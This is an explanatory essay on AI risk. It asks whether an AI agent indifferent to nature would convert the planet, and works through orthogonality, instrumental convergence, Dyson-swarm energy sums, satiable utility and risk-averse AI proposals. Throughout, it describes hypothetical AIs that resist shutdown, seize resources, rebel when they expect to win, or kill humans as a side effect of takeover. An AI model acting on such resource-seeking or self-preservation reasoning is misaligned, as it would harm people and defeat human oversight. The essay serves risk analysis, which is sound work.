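# Would a capable agent that does not care about nature convert the planet, and is that hypothetical evidence of risk?

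## The argument and its terms

In the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), planet conversion is a hypothetical catastrophe in which an AI system uses most of the Earth's matter, surface or sunlight for its own ends, and the biosphere dies as a side effect. The best-known illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a self-improving AI tasked with raising a paperclip factory's output. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, quotes him as saying that the system "starts transforming first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into factories. Planet conversion is informally called "tiling the planet". Bostrom uses the verb in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, in which an AI's construction projects "tile all of the Earth's surface with solar panels", reactors and computing facilities, and people die from the loss of habitat.

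Arguments about planet conversion tend to have three steps. First, a sceptic points out that humans are far stronger than other species and have still left much of nature intact, so a stronger AI might also spare people and nature. Kiel Brennan-Marquez makes this case in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work people can do. A misaligned one has goals that differ from its makers' goals.) Brennan-Marquez writes that humans could eradicate bees and could come close to eradicating jellyfish. In practice, they protect bees for the pollination, swim away from jellyfish because that is easier than fighting them, and ignore plankton.

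The standard response is that this peace depends on people liking parts of nature and needing a good deal of it. An agent that did not value nature at all would, with enough power and time, find other uses for the ground, the sunlight and the atoms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the analogy with human conservation wishful thinking in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect an AI to end up with strange desires of its own, and think a humanlike wish to preserve things would be a fluke.

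The third move is a critique of that response. The critic can grant that such an agent would convert the planet if it were unopposed and had as much time as it wanted, but argues that this situation will probably never arise, so what the agent would do in it is weak evidence about actual risk. The response and the critique can both be right, because the response describes what an agent is disposed to do and the critique concerns how likely it is to get the chance.

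### Agents and what they value

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its goals. Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system in nearly the same words in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on machine motivation. He adds that such systems face the same pressures whether they are built with neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

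A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that a higher number means the agent prefers that outcome. With such a rule an agent can score any action, by taking the number for each possible outcome, weighting it by the outcome's probability, and adding up:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action *a*, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes that action, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. Suppose a chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins. An action with a 50% chance of ten wins and a 50% chance of none has an expected utility of 5. A forest affects this calculation only if felling it or keeping it changes the number of games the robot wins. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, however small the gain, is a maximiser. Researchers disagree about whether capable systems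 must behave like one.

An agent values a thing intrinsically if it values it for itself, and instrumentally if it values it for what it can do. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, applies the same distinction to goals, describing final goals as an agent's reason for being and merely instrumental goals as means to them. A farmer who keeps a hedge because it shelters the sheep has an instrumental reason to keep it, and loses that reason once the sheep are gone. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes the same point about an AI whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi. The AI might cooperate with people for years, but it would stop at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying them.

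An indifferent agent places no intrinsic value on humans or nature and is not hostile to them. Brennan-Marquez uses "indifference" differently, to mean paying no attention, as humans pay none to plankton. The indifferent agent of the standard response may study plankton closely, including their carbon content, without caring what happens to them. Brennan-Marquez concedes that even inattention does not guarantee safety, since humans never set out to harm most of the rainforest species they have harmed.

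### Two theses about goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis offers an explanation of how a highly intelligent system could fail to care about the living world. It holds that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a superb planner could in principle devote all of that skill to counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent mind might lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is compatible with the existence of moral facts, since a mind could plan flawlessly and still lack whatever faculty would let it grasp those facts fully.

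The thesis is about what is possible, and it supports less than people sometimes claim. If it is true, we can't assume that a machine will care about forests just because it is intelligent. That leaves open how often real development would produce a machine that doesn't care about them, and Bostrom notes that a logically possible combination of mind and goal may be hard to build. He thinks a goal like calculating pi is probably easier to build in than human values, but he also notes that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives.

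The other thesis is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. Omohundro introduced the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot cannot win games if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. More computing power would help it play better, so it also has a reason to acquire resources, and it would do so "without regard for anyone else's safety". In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro added that agents have a reason to acquire resources early, because they can use them for longer and rivals cannot use them in the meantime. He called such tendencies drives, and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteracted them.

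Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because nobody has a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one serves almost any purpose a person in a modern society might have. He writes instead of instrumental values, such as survival and more resources, that would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. A wide range still allows exceptions, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Bostrom also warns that convergence lets an observer predict the values an agent will pursue, but not the particular acts by which it will pursue them. Converting the planet is a particular act, so getting from "it will seek resources" to "it will take this planet" requires several more assumptions.

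### The response in five premises

Written out in full, the response runs as follows.

1. The agent has no intrinsic care for nature.
2. More resources keep serving its goal, up to planetary scale.
3. The planet is worth more to it than the cost of taking it.
4. No rule, rival, trade or fear restrains it.
5. It has the power and the time.

Conclusion: the agent converts the planet.

For an agent that acts on its expected gains, the conclusion follows if all five premises are true, so the dispute is over the premises. Orthogonality shows that the first *can* be true. Instrumental convergence supports the second but leaves room for satiable goals, which extra resources soon stop advancing noticeably. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to expect a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) to settle for modest resources. It could use spare matter to think faster and for longer, to create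 new lives or simulated civilisations, or to build backups and defences. Such projects "could easily consume far more than one planet's worth of resources".

Premise 3 requires only that taking the Earth be worthwhile for the agent. The Earth need not be the best source of resources, because an agent able to mine the asteroids may be able to mine the Earth as well. Whether taking it is worthwhile depends on how much energy and matter the agent would gain and on the technology it has. Bostrom accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient ways to acquire resources or to turn raw matter into something useful.

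The restraints in premise 4 are of different kinds. A rule is part of the agent's own make-up, for instance a refusal to take what others already hold. A trade gives the agent something in return for leaving nature alone. Fear can include fear of observers the agent has never met: Bostrom points out that a superintelligence might assign a significant probability to living inside a simulation run by another superintelligence, and might act accordingly. He also says that rivals introduce strategic considerations that "we do not currently fully comprehend". Rivals also affect premises 3 and 5. A rival that can only do damage gives the agent more to lose by taking the planet, which falls under premise 3, while a rival that can stop the agent outright removes the power that premise 5 requires. Anyone who estimates the premises separately therefore risks counting the same rival two or three times.

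People apply Bostrom's forecast more broadly than he does. He describes infrastructure spreading from the home planet in an expanding sphere, but only for a "singleton", a superintelligence with no significant rivals or opposition. He therefore assumes premise 5 and much of premise 4.

### Could, would if, and will

Without premise 5, the other four premises still support the conditional claim that if the agent had the power and the time, it would convert the planet. But they have no bearing on how likely the antecedent (the "if" part) is to come true.

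Three claims are easy to confuse here. "It could convert the planet" is about ability, and "it would, if it had the chance" is about disposition. "It will" is a prediction, which requires both the ability and the disposition in an agent that somebody has actually built. For example, suppose most people would wipe out malaria-carrying mosquitoes if a cheap method existed that harmed nothing else. That could be true of people today even if nobody ever finds the method, so we could not infer from it how long the mosquitoes will survive.

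Brennan-Marquez similarly distinguishes between having the capability to eradicate humanity, having the will to do it, and actually doing it, and argues that capability alone gives no reason to expect eradication, because greater capability makes avoiding humans easier too. This seems right about an agent whose only concern with humans is that they are in its way. It works less well against premises 2 and 3, where the agent wants the land, matter and sunlight themselves and would have to go without them to avoid humanity.

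Formal work on the subject is often conditional in the same way. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks under what conditions a self-interested AGI would seize power or eliminate human control rather than remain cooperative. He models the AGI as a decision-maker that may face shutdown. An answer would be a list of conditions, and researchers would still have to find out whether they hold.

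For any future agent, the chance that it converts the planet by this route is the chance that premises 1 to 4 are true of it, multiplied by the chance that, if they are, it gets unopposed power and enough time. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 90% sure of premises 1 to 4. The risk is 0.9% if the second chance is 1%, and 45% if it is 50%, so confidence about the agent's disposition does not by itself determine the risk.

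Raising one's estimate of the danger after hearing the response is a further inference, and whether it is justified depends on what the person already believed. Someone who had assumed that any powerful AI would leave the forests alone has a reason to raise their estimate, but someone who already accepted premises 1 to 4 and doubted only whether an AI would ever get such power does not.

### Human extinction and the death of nature

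Planet conversion would presumably kill humans along with everything else, but human extinction and the destruction of nature could each happen without the other. An AI might kill people because they could switch it off or build a competitor, but have no such reason to destroy a forest. That AI would not need a goal that could use a planet's worth of resources. Conversely, an AI might keep some people alive in artificial habitats while the biosphere outside died.

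The distinction is essential to reading *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI*, a 2024 LessWrong forum post whose full title goes on to ask whether nature, at least, will continue. Many people take comfort in thinking that forests would reclaim the cities after a nuclear war or runaway warming. The post argues that AI differs from those disasters because it would still be there afterwards, using the same sunlight and atoms that living things need. It allows for exceptions, including extreme misuse by people and a system that happens to value nature for its own sake, but treats them as unlikely.

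The post's thesis is therefore that nature would not survive an AI that had *already* wiped out humanity. The post does not address how likely an AI is to do that. This starting point makes the thesis much easier to defend, because it grants most of what a sceptic would contest. An AI that has killed everyone has demonstrated enormous power, overcome any human resistance, and shown at least that it did not care much about people.

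Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed the starting point instead. In a comment under the post, he wrote that literal human extinction is unlikely even if a misaligned AI takes over, because the AI might be at least slightly kind or have reasons of trade or decision theory to spare people. He thought similar reasons would apply to nature to the extent that humans or aliens care about it.

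## What an indifferent agent would gain from taking the planet

Premise 3 of the response holds that the agent would gain more than it would lose by taking the planet. Sceptics often doubt this because the Earth is a small part of the available resources. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of that, so an AI able to work in space might go elsewhere.

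An AI whose goals concerned only data or software would still have uses for matter and energy, because software needs chips, electricity and cooling. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, another page in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the example of mining to answer the objection that such an AI would have no use for land and ore. People have no built-in feelings about what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig enormous pits there because they want things made of metal.

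### Harvesting both

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that the agent gains from harvesting the biosphere if this yields more energy than it uses. This holds even if the Sun has more energy, because the agent can harvest both. Forests clearly yield more energy than harvesting them uses, since people have always gathered firewood at an energy profit.

Soares adds that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day. He warns that he was quoting from memory and had not done the calculation for years. As a rough check, an average square metre of the Earth absorbs about 240 watts over day and night, or 21 megajoules a day. Burning 11 or 12 kilograms of dry wood releases ten times that much energy. A forest can hold that much biomass per square metre, but grassland, desert and open ocean hold far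 less, so his figure is too high for the planet as a whole.

If it were right everywhere, the whole biosphere would hold about 10²³ joules. That would be a large gain for an agent confined to the Earth, since it would supply humanity's present energy use for roughly 170 years. It would be trivial for an agent that already collected all of the Sun's output, which would receive that much in less than a thousandth of a second.

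The claim that the agent "can harvest both" also assumes that it has machines to spare. Early on, any machine felling trees could be building solar panels instead, so the agent would leave the forest alone for as long as building panels was more useful. It would still harvest the forest once it ran out of better projects.

### The price of a gap in the collectors

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). To keep the Earth lit, the AI would have to leave a gap and give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77.18. Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to give someone $77.18, and Yudkowsky argues that the AI likewise would not leave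 the gap just because the loss is small.

The fraction comes from comparing the Earth's disc, which has radius R, with a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance d:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6,371 km / (2 × 149.6 million km))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Yudkowsky means the comparison narrowly. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than his $170 billion would. Similarly, an AI that wanted people to live would not need a large solar system, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The size of the solar system therefore adds almost nothing to the case for safety, whether or not the AI cares. This narrow point seems right, though critics reply that sparing the Earth would take such a small share of the AI's resources that even a very slight motive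 would be enough.

The price itself is less certain than the calculation suggests. A gap of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ works only if it follows the Earth, which moves by its own diameter about every seven minutes. A fixed gap of the same size would light the Earth for a few minutes a year. To light it all year, a fixed gap would have to run right round the Sun as a band along the Earth's orbit, as wide as the Earth appears from the Sun. The band's angular width is 2R/d, and its share of the sky is

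(2π × 2R/d) / 4π = R/d ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

That is about 94,000 times the area of the moving gap, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is about $7 million.

Satellites in ordinary orbits could not leave such a band empty. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so every satellite crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice per circuit. The agent would have to turn satellites edge-on as they passed between the Earth and the Sun, or use the pressure of sunlight to hold them out of the way.

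Both fractions are also calculated as if the Sun were a point. If the collectors orbit at Mercury's distance, a gap that leaves the Sun's whole disc visible from the Earth must be about 67 times as wide as the Earth, and most of the light that passes through it misses the Earth. Unless a second layer catches that stray light, the collectors lose about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output through a moving gap and about 0.7% through a fixed one. Yudkowsky's figure is therefore a minimum, which a careful design could approach.

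### Destruction as a side effect

An agent that darkened the Earth in this way would destroy nature without using any of it. Soares writes that even if the AI never touches the biosphere, the biosphere will freeze once the AI has wrapped up the Sun. Freezing is not quite certain, because the collectors have to get rid of the energy they use. If they radiate it evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much power as before, but as infrared, and might stay warm. Most of the biosphere would still die, because plants cannot live on infrared. Leaving a gap in the collectors for sunlight to reach the Earth would not be enough, because the Earth would then receive both the sunlight and the infrared, roughly twice its present heating.

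Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees with much of Soares's post but accepts that side effects matter. In a comment under the post, he calls climate damage from rapid industrialisation both more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere. He considers the energy in the biosphere negligible compared with the time an AI could save by ignoring that damage.

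Waste heat is the easiest by-product to calculate. Almost all the energy that people or machines use on Earth ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), uses this fact to argue that energy use cannot keep growing for long. His inputs are sunlight of 1,360 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere, of which the Earth reflects 29.3%. Multiplying the remainder by the area of the Earth's disc gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of absorbed sunlight. Murphy puts humanity's energy use at 18 terawatts, which rounds to 2 × 10¹³ watts. At 2.3% a year it would grow tenfold each century, so it would match the absorbed sunlight after

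100 years × log₁₀(1.2 × 10¹⁷ / 2 × 10¹³) ≈ 380 years

Starting from 18 terawatts adds only about five years. In Murphy's simple model, doubling the heat input this way raises the average surface temperature from about 15 °C to 63 °C. A century earlier, when waste heat is a tenth of absorbed sunlight, the warming is about 6 °C. The model omits feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would increase the warming.

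Slower growth in energy use would mostly delay the point at which a planet becomes uninhabitable. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) models Earth-like planets where a technological species' energy use grows exponentially. According to Discover's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero*, growth of about 1% a year would end habitable conditions within roughly a thousand years.

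Murphy uses his calculation to show that such growth is absurd, and he does not expect it to happen. Growth in human energy use has already slowed, and he expects the population growth behind it to end and the fossil fuels to run out. An AI's industry might not face those limits, and it might also grow much faster. Going from 2 × 10¹³ watts to 1.2 × 10¹⁷ takes between 12 and 13 doublings. At 2.3% a year each doubling takes 30 years, but an industry that doubled every year would get there in about 13 years.

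The limit applies mainly to nuclear power and to energy beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, since most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. They would do their damage by shading the ground instead. At roughly 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, panels that met all of humanity's present demand would cover about 0.1% of the Earth's surface, and after ten doublings of demand they would cover all of it.

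An agent that does not care about nature would still have a reason to avoid overheating the planet, because its computers need cooling. It might move its hottest industries into space, where it could keep adding radiators. But electronics can run at temperatures that would kill a forest, so the need to cool its machines would not stop it from heating the planet beyond what many living things can survive.

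In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, Levin doubts that industry would kill people as a side effect, because people would fight back. He expects an AI takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction. His objection is a good one while people can still shut down factories. Forests can't fight back, so the objection applies to them only if people can still defend them and choose to.

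### Is the planet's matter any use?

Iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium make up more than 90% of the Earth's mass. All four are useful, but advanced machines also need scarcer elements, and an agent might run out of those long before it had used much of the planet. Life is a loose precedent, since after billions of years of evolution, living things still contain only a tiny fraction of the Earth's carbon.

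This is a good reason to doubt that an agent would use the whole planet, but a weaker reason to expect the biosphere to survive, because the biosphere is a thin layer at the surface that an agent could destroy without touching the mantle. Scarcity might even increase the damage. If an element makes up ten parts per million of the crust, getting one tonne of it means processing at least 100,000 tonnes of rock. An agent would stop when another tonne was no longer worth the resources it took to extract, but it might have stripped a great deal of land by then.

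Energy is the other obstacle. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes at least 2.2 × 10³² joules. All the sunlight the Earth absorbs would take nearly 60 million years to supply that much, so an agent confined to the Earth could not dismantle it using sunlight alone. The Sun's entire output would supply it in about a week. Dismantling the Earth therefore makes sense only for an agent that already has a swarm or a comparable source of power.

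In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe how a civilisation might build a swarm of solar collectors out of Mercury. Machines would mine the planet, turn the material into large, light mirrors and put these into orbit, where they would focus sunlight onto engines or solar cells. Part of the energy would power more mining. The project would start with one square kilometre of solar panels. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the collected sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of this goes into lifting material off the planet, that half the material is suitable for collectors, and that processing the material takes five years.

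Those assumptions produce very fast growth. At Mercury's distance, one square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 gigawatts, of which 0.3 gigawatts goes into lifting material. Lifting a kilogram takes about 9 megajoules, so in five years the machines lift about 5 billion kilograms, and half of that makes about 670 square kilometres of new mirror. Six such rounds, or 30 years, are enough to enclose the Sun, which is close to the 31 years that Armstrong and Sandberg calculate. If each round were ten times less productive, the project would need about nine rounds, or 45 years. Most of the mining happens in the last four years, so the Earth would lose almost no sunlight for decades before losing nearly all of it.

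Earlier estimates were less encouraging. Dyson calculated that taking apart a planet the size of Jupiter and rearranging the material would use 800 years of the Sun's total output, according to *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008). The builders would need that energy before they had the sphere to collect it, and construction would probably take much longer than a thousand years. The same paper notes that thin panels might avoid the problem because they need far less material. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) agrees with Dyson that a complete sphere is practically impossible as a mechanical structure, but estimates that a swarm of simple mirrors would take about fifty years to build.

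Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, if right, also weaken the case for mining the Earth. Half of Mercury's mass would make mirrors half a millimetre thick, and they think a film of about a thousandth of a millimetre, on a framework of struts, would probably do. Mercury would then have more than enough material, so an agent that wanted the Sun's energy would not need the Earth's iron. Lifting a kilogram off the Earth also takes about 63 megajoules, seven times as much as on Mercury, while on most asteroids it takes almost none because their gravity is so weak. The agent would therefore have reason to take the Earth last, but not to leave it alone, since it could use the Earth's material as well.

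The machinery might be impossible to build. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature and to automate any task. They treat self-copying machines and AI as plausible within the next few millennia, and their 31 years don't include the wait before construction starts. They also concede that it is much easier to show that a machine is compatible with physics than to estimate when, how or whether anyone could build it. Nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock, and without one the swarm could not grow in this way.

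These doubts apply most strongly to projects in space and in the Earth's interior. Covering the surface would only require vastly more of the mines, power stations and solar panels that people already build.

### What hurry does to the price

How much the Earth is worth also depends on how soon the agent wants results. Earth already has mines, factories and power lines, whereas getting metal from asteroids would take a long journey and new equipment. For an industry that doubles every year, a tonne of metal today is worth as much as eight tonnes that arrive in three years. An AI that started on Earth would therefore value the resources around it, where the living things are, most highly when it had little else.

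Sparing nature would also slow the agent down. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth liveable enough for humans would delay an AI by something closer to a month than a year, and he thinks that on views like Soares's the delay would be only hours or days. The cost of a delay depends on the agent's discount rate, the rate at which it values later results less than earlier ones. If δ is the annual rate and τ is the delay in years, the agent loses this share of everything it expects to gain:

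1 − e^(−δτ)

If an agent discounts the future at 10% a year, a month's delay reduces the total value of its prospects by about 0.8%. At a rate of one billionth a year, the reduction is less than one part in ten billion. By leaving the same forests standing, the impatient agent therefore loses a share of its prospects roughly a hundred million times as large as the patient agent does.

Competition can make even a patient agent hurry. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover is conflict between powerful AI systems. Moving a few days faster gains AI systems as a group almost nothing in the long run, but it may let one system take a much larger share from the others. Soares doubts that such contests would last long, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage. He thinks an AI would have a reason to hurry even without rivals, because the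 universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep passing permanently out of reach. An AI that launches its probes sooner can reach more of them. Christiano considers the loss from a short delay minuscule.

A patient agent without rivals could build on the Moon and Mercury first and leave the Earth until last. The biosphere might then survive for a long time. But once the other sites were in use, the agent would have the same reason as before to take the Earth, unless its goal no longer required more resources.

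## Whether a limited goal limits the use of resources

Premise 2 of the response holds that more resources keep serving the agent's goal, up to planetary scale. This is easy to accept for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, but it seems wrong for one that wants a fixed number of paperclips or the answer to one question, because such a goal can be completed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that even agents with limited goals might convert most of their surroundings into infrastructure, a failure he called infrastructure profusion.

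### Two goals with an end

The Riemann hypothesis is an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to the Wikipedia article *Instrumental convergence*, Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that an AI designed to solve it might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

A single proof or disproof would satisfy this goal, but the agent doesn't know how much computing it will take to find one. Until it does, each additional computer slightly raises the chance of finding an answer. The example therefore depends on the problem being hard for the AI. If the AI quickly found a proof on the machines it already had, it would need more machines only to check its work.

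*Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of a chapter by Bostrom, describes his example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it always gains more by checking again, to become surer that there are really ten, than by stopping.

The number makes no difference, so suppose the goal is exactly one million paperclips. The agent's utility is 1 if there are exactly a million and 0 otherwise, and it is 99.9% sure that there are. If it stops now, its expected utility is

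EU(stop) = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

A recount doesn't change the number of paperclips, but it may reveal a mistake, and the agent can then make a missing paperclip or melt a surplus one. Suppose that a recount and any repair cut the chance of error to 0.01%. Then

EU(recount) = 0.9999

A maximiser recounts to gain the extra 0.0009. If each further recount also cuts the chance of error tenfold, the next one adds 0.00009 and the one after that 0.000009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an agent with no other concerns never stops recounting.

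Recounting a million paperclips takes little energy, but repeated counts soon stop making the agent more certain of the total. A faulty camera may give the same wrong count every time, so the agent would need different instruments, and then research into how its instruments and memory might fail. If the paperclips have to last, it would also need to guard them. All of this could use a lot of matter and energy. It would use up a planet only if more machinery could always reduce some remaining doubt, which the example assumes without showing.

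The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, objects that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." The paperclip counter is a good reply because it has no wish to dominate anyone. It takes resources only because each one slightly raises its expected utility and nothing counts against taking them.

The agent would stop recounting sooner if it also cared very slightly about saving energy. Suppose the energy used in each recount lowers its utility by a millionth of a unit. The third recount still adds more utility than that, but the fourth would add only 0.0000009, so the agent stops after three. An agent that cares only about its paperclips doesn't mind using energy unless that puts the paperclips at risk.

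Even this agent would take into account the danger to its paperclips. If it is 99.9% certain that it has them, more checking and guarding can add at most 0.001 to its expected utility. It would therefore not try to seize the planet if the attempt had more than a 0.1% chance of losing the paperclips for good. But this restrains the agent only while somebody can fight back, and premise 5 assumes that nobody can. The agent might also see people who could destroy its paperclips as another source of doubt to remove.

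### Satiable goals

The paperclip counter has a satiable goal. A simple utility function for such a goal is

U(R) = 1 − e^(−R/k)

Here R is the amount of resources the agent uses, and k sets how quickly utility levels off as R grows. Utility rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it. The agent has 63% of all possible utility at R = k and 99.995% at R = 10k. At R = 30k the shortfall is e^(−30), or about 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so all further resources together add less than 10⁻¹³.

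With a linear utility function, U(R) = R/k, the agent's billionth planet adds as much utility as its first, so the Earth never becomes nearly worthless to it. A logarithmic function such as U(R) = ln(1 + R/k) lies between the two. The table gives the value of the next k units of resources as a share of the value of the first k.

| Resources already used | Linear | Logarithmic | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
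| 10k | 1 | 0.13 | 0.000045 |
| 30k | 1 | 0.046 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1,000k | 1 | 0.0014 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ |

Diminishing returns are a much weaker condition than satiability, because an agent with logarithmic utility still values each extra planet, though less than the last.

Even the saturating agent strictly prefers more. If it cares about nothing else at all, it will take the Earth for a gain of 10⁻¹³, or for a far smaller one. But a tiny competing value is enough to stop it. If a living Earth is worth a trillionth of a unit of utility to the agent, it will spare the Earth once it has about 28k of resources from elsewhere, because e^(−28) is less than 10⁻¹². A small running cost also works. If every further k of resources costs the agent c units of utility, it stops at

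R = k × ln(1/c)

which for a cost of one millionth is about 14k.

A tiny competing value can also work against nature. Suppose an agent mainly wants something satiable but also has a faint desire for paperclips, and values each additional paperclip as much as the last. Once its main goal is nearly satisfied, the agent will act on the faint desire, which gives it a reason to take another planet. A satiable main goal is therefore reassuring only if the agent's other goals are satiable too, or if something outweighs them.

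The size of k matters just as much. If k is a tonne of steel, the agent has almost nothing left to gain after 30 tonnes. If k is a thousand times the mass of the Earth, the agent's utility rises almost exactly linearly until it has used up the whole Earth, and it is still far from its maximum.

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon makes a similar point using AIs that want up to *n* copies of a particular genome. If *n* is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of all of it, since a trillionth already holds enough copies. If *n* is as many as the universe can hold, it prefers the 10% chance. If *n* is vastly larger than that, the AI might stake everything on a tiny chance that unknown physics gives access to far more resources. Salamon thinks even this AI might be cautious about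 ordinary resources, because having twice as much of the universe would not make its physics experiments twice as useful. She suggests that the drive for resources Omohundro described is general but weaker than people might have expected.

### Making an AI easy to satisfy

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, proposes training AIs to value money and other resources in this saturating way. Its main example is an AI with k equal to $100. The AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe:

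0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)) ≈ 0.5001, compared with 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The purpose is to make a misaligned AI cheap to buy off. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to about ten cents a day. With k at $1 million, the price rises to about $3.94 million, which could still be affordable for very capable AI labour.

The paper gives reasons to think these odd preferences would be stable, even though a clever AI might be expected to reason its way out of them. They obey the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody could exploit the AI with a series of trades that each looked good to it but together left it poorer. The AI would also accept exactly the same bets with a million dollars as with one, so it would not take bigger risks as it got richer.

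The proposal offers much less protection against an AI in the position the response describes. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that the deal works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in a rebellion. An AI that is certain it would succeed would turn down a 99% chance of any payment, however large. This utility function could prevent dangerous gambles by weaker AIs, but an AI that could easily take the planet would need some other reason to leave it alone.

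A reader on Forethought's newsletter suggests that diminishing utility is also needed to stop AIs from using up the world's resources to make sure they have finished a task. Diminishing utility in the task alone would not be enough, because the paperclip counter already gains no utility from paperclips after the millionth. The AI would also have to value the resources it keeps, so that each recount left it with less of something it wanted.

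Existing models are averse to risk, but they do not look satiable. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured their risk premium, the share of a gamble's average payout that a model would give up for certainty. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the premium was about 5% at the lowest stakes and about 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5's premium rose from 10% to 24%, while two smaller open-weight models stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. The paper leaves open whether the larger models were copying human habits from their training data or had learned extra caution in later training.

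A saturating utility function would make the premium rise much more steeply with the size of the prize. With such a function, an agent that paid a 5% premium on an even chance of some prize would pay about 43% if the prize were ten times as large, and 93% if it were a hundred times as large. The models' answers are closer to ordinary diminishing returns. They are also about money, so they may be a poor guide to what a much more powerful agent would do with land and sunlight.

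Training can change an agent's attitude to risk. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training models to have a particular character made them risk-averse in situations unlike those in the training data. The models had between 9 billion and 31 billion parameters, and the paper leaves open whether their preferences were coherent enough for deals to work. Developers can't safely test a model by giving it a real opportunity to take over the world, so they would have to hope that caution learned with small sums carried over to one.

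### Satisficers

A designer could instead keep the goal and change how the agent chooses actions. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected result meets a set threshold. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong describes a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten, its expected number is nine, which meets the target. With a threshold of 0.99, the agent with a million paperclips would likewise have stopped before the first recount.

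A threshold doesn't determine which of the acceptable actions the agent takes. Buying a box of paperclips would meet it, and so would turning the planet into a paperclip factory. One commenter on Armstrong's post notes that Armstrong's satisficer would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. The commenter suggests capping the count at nine in every outcome before taking the average. That rules out the gamble, but an agent that maximises the capped average would again keep checking its paperclips for ever.

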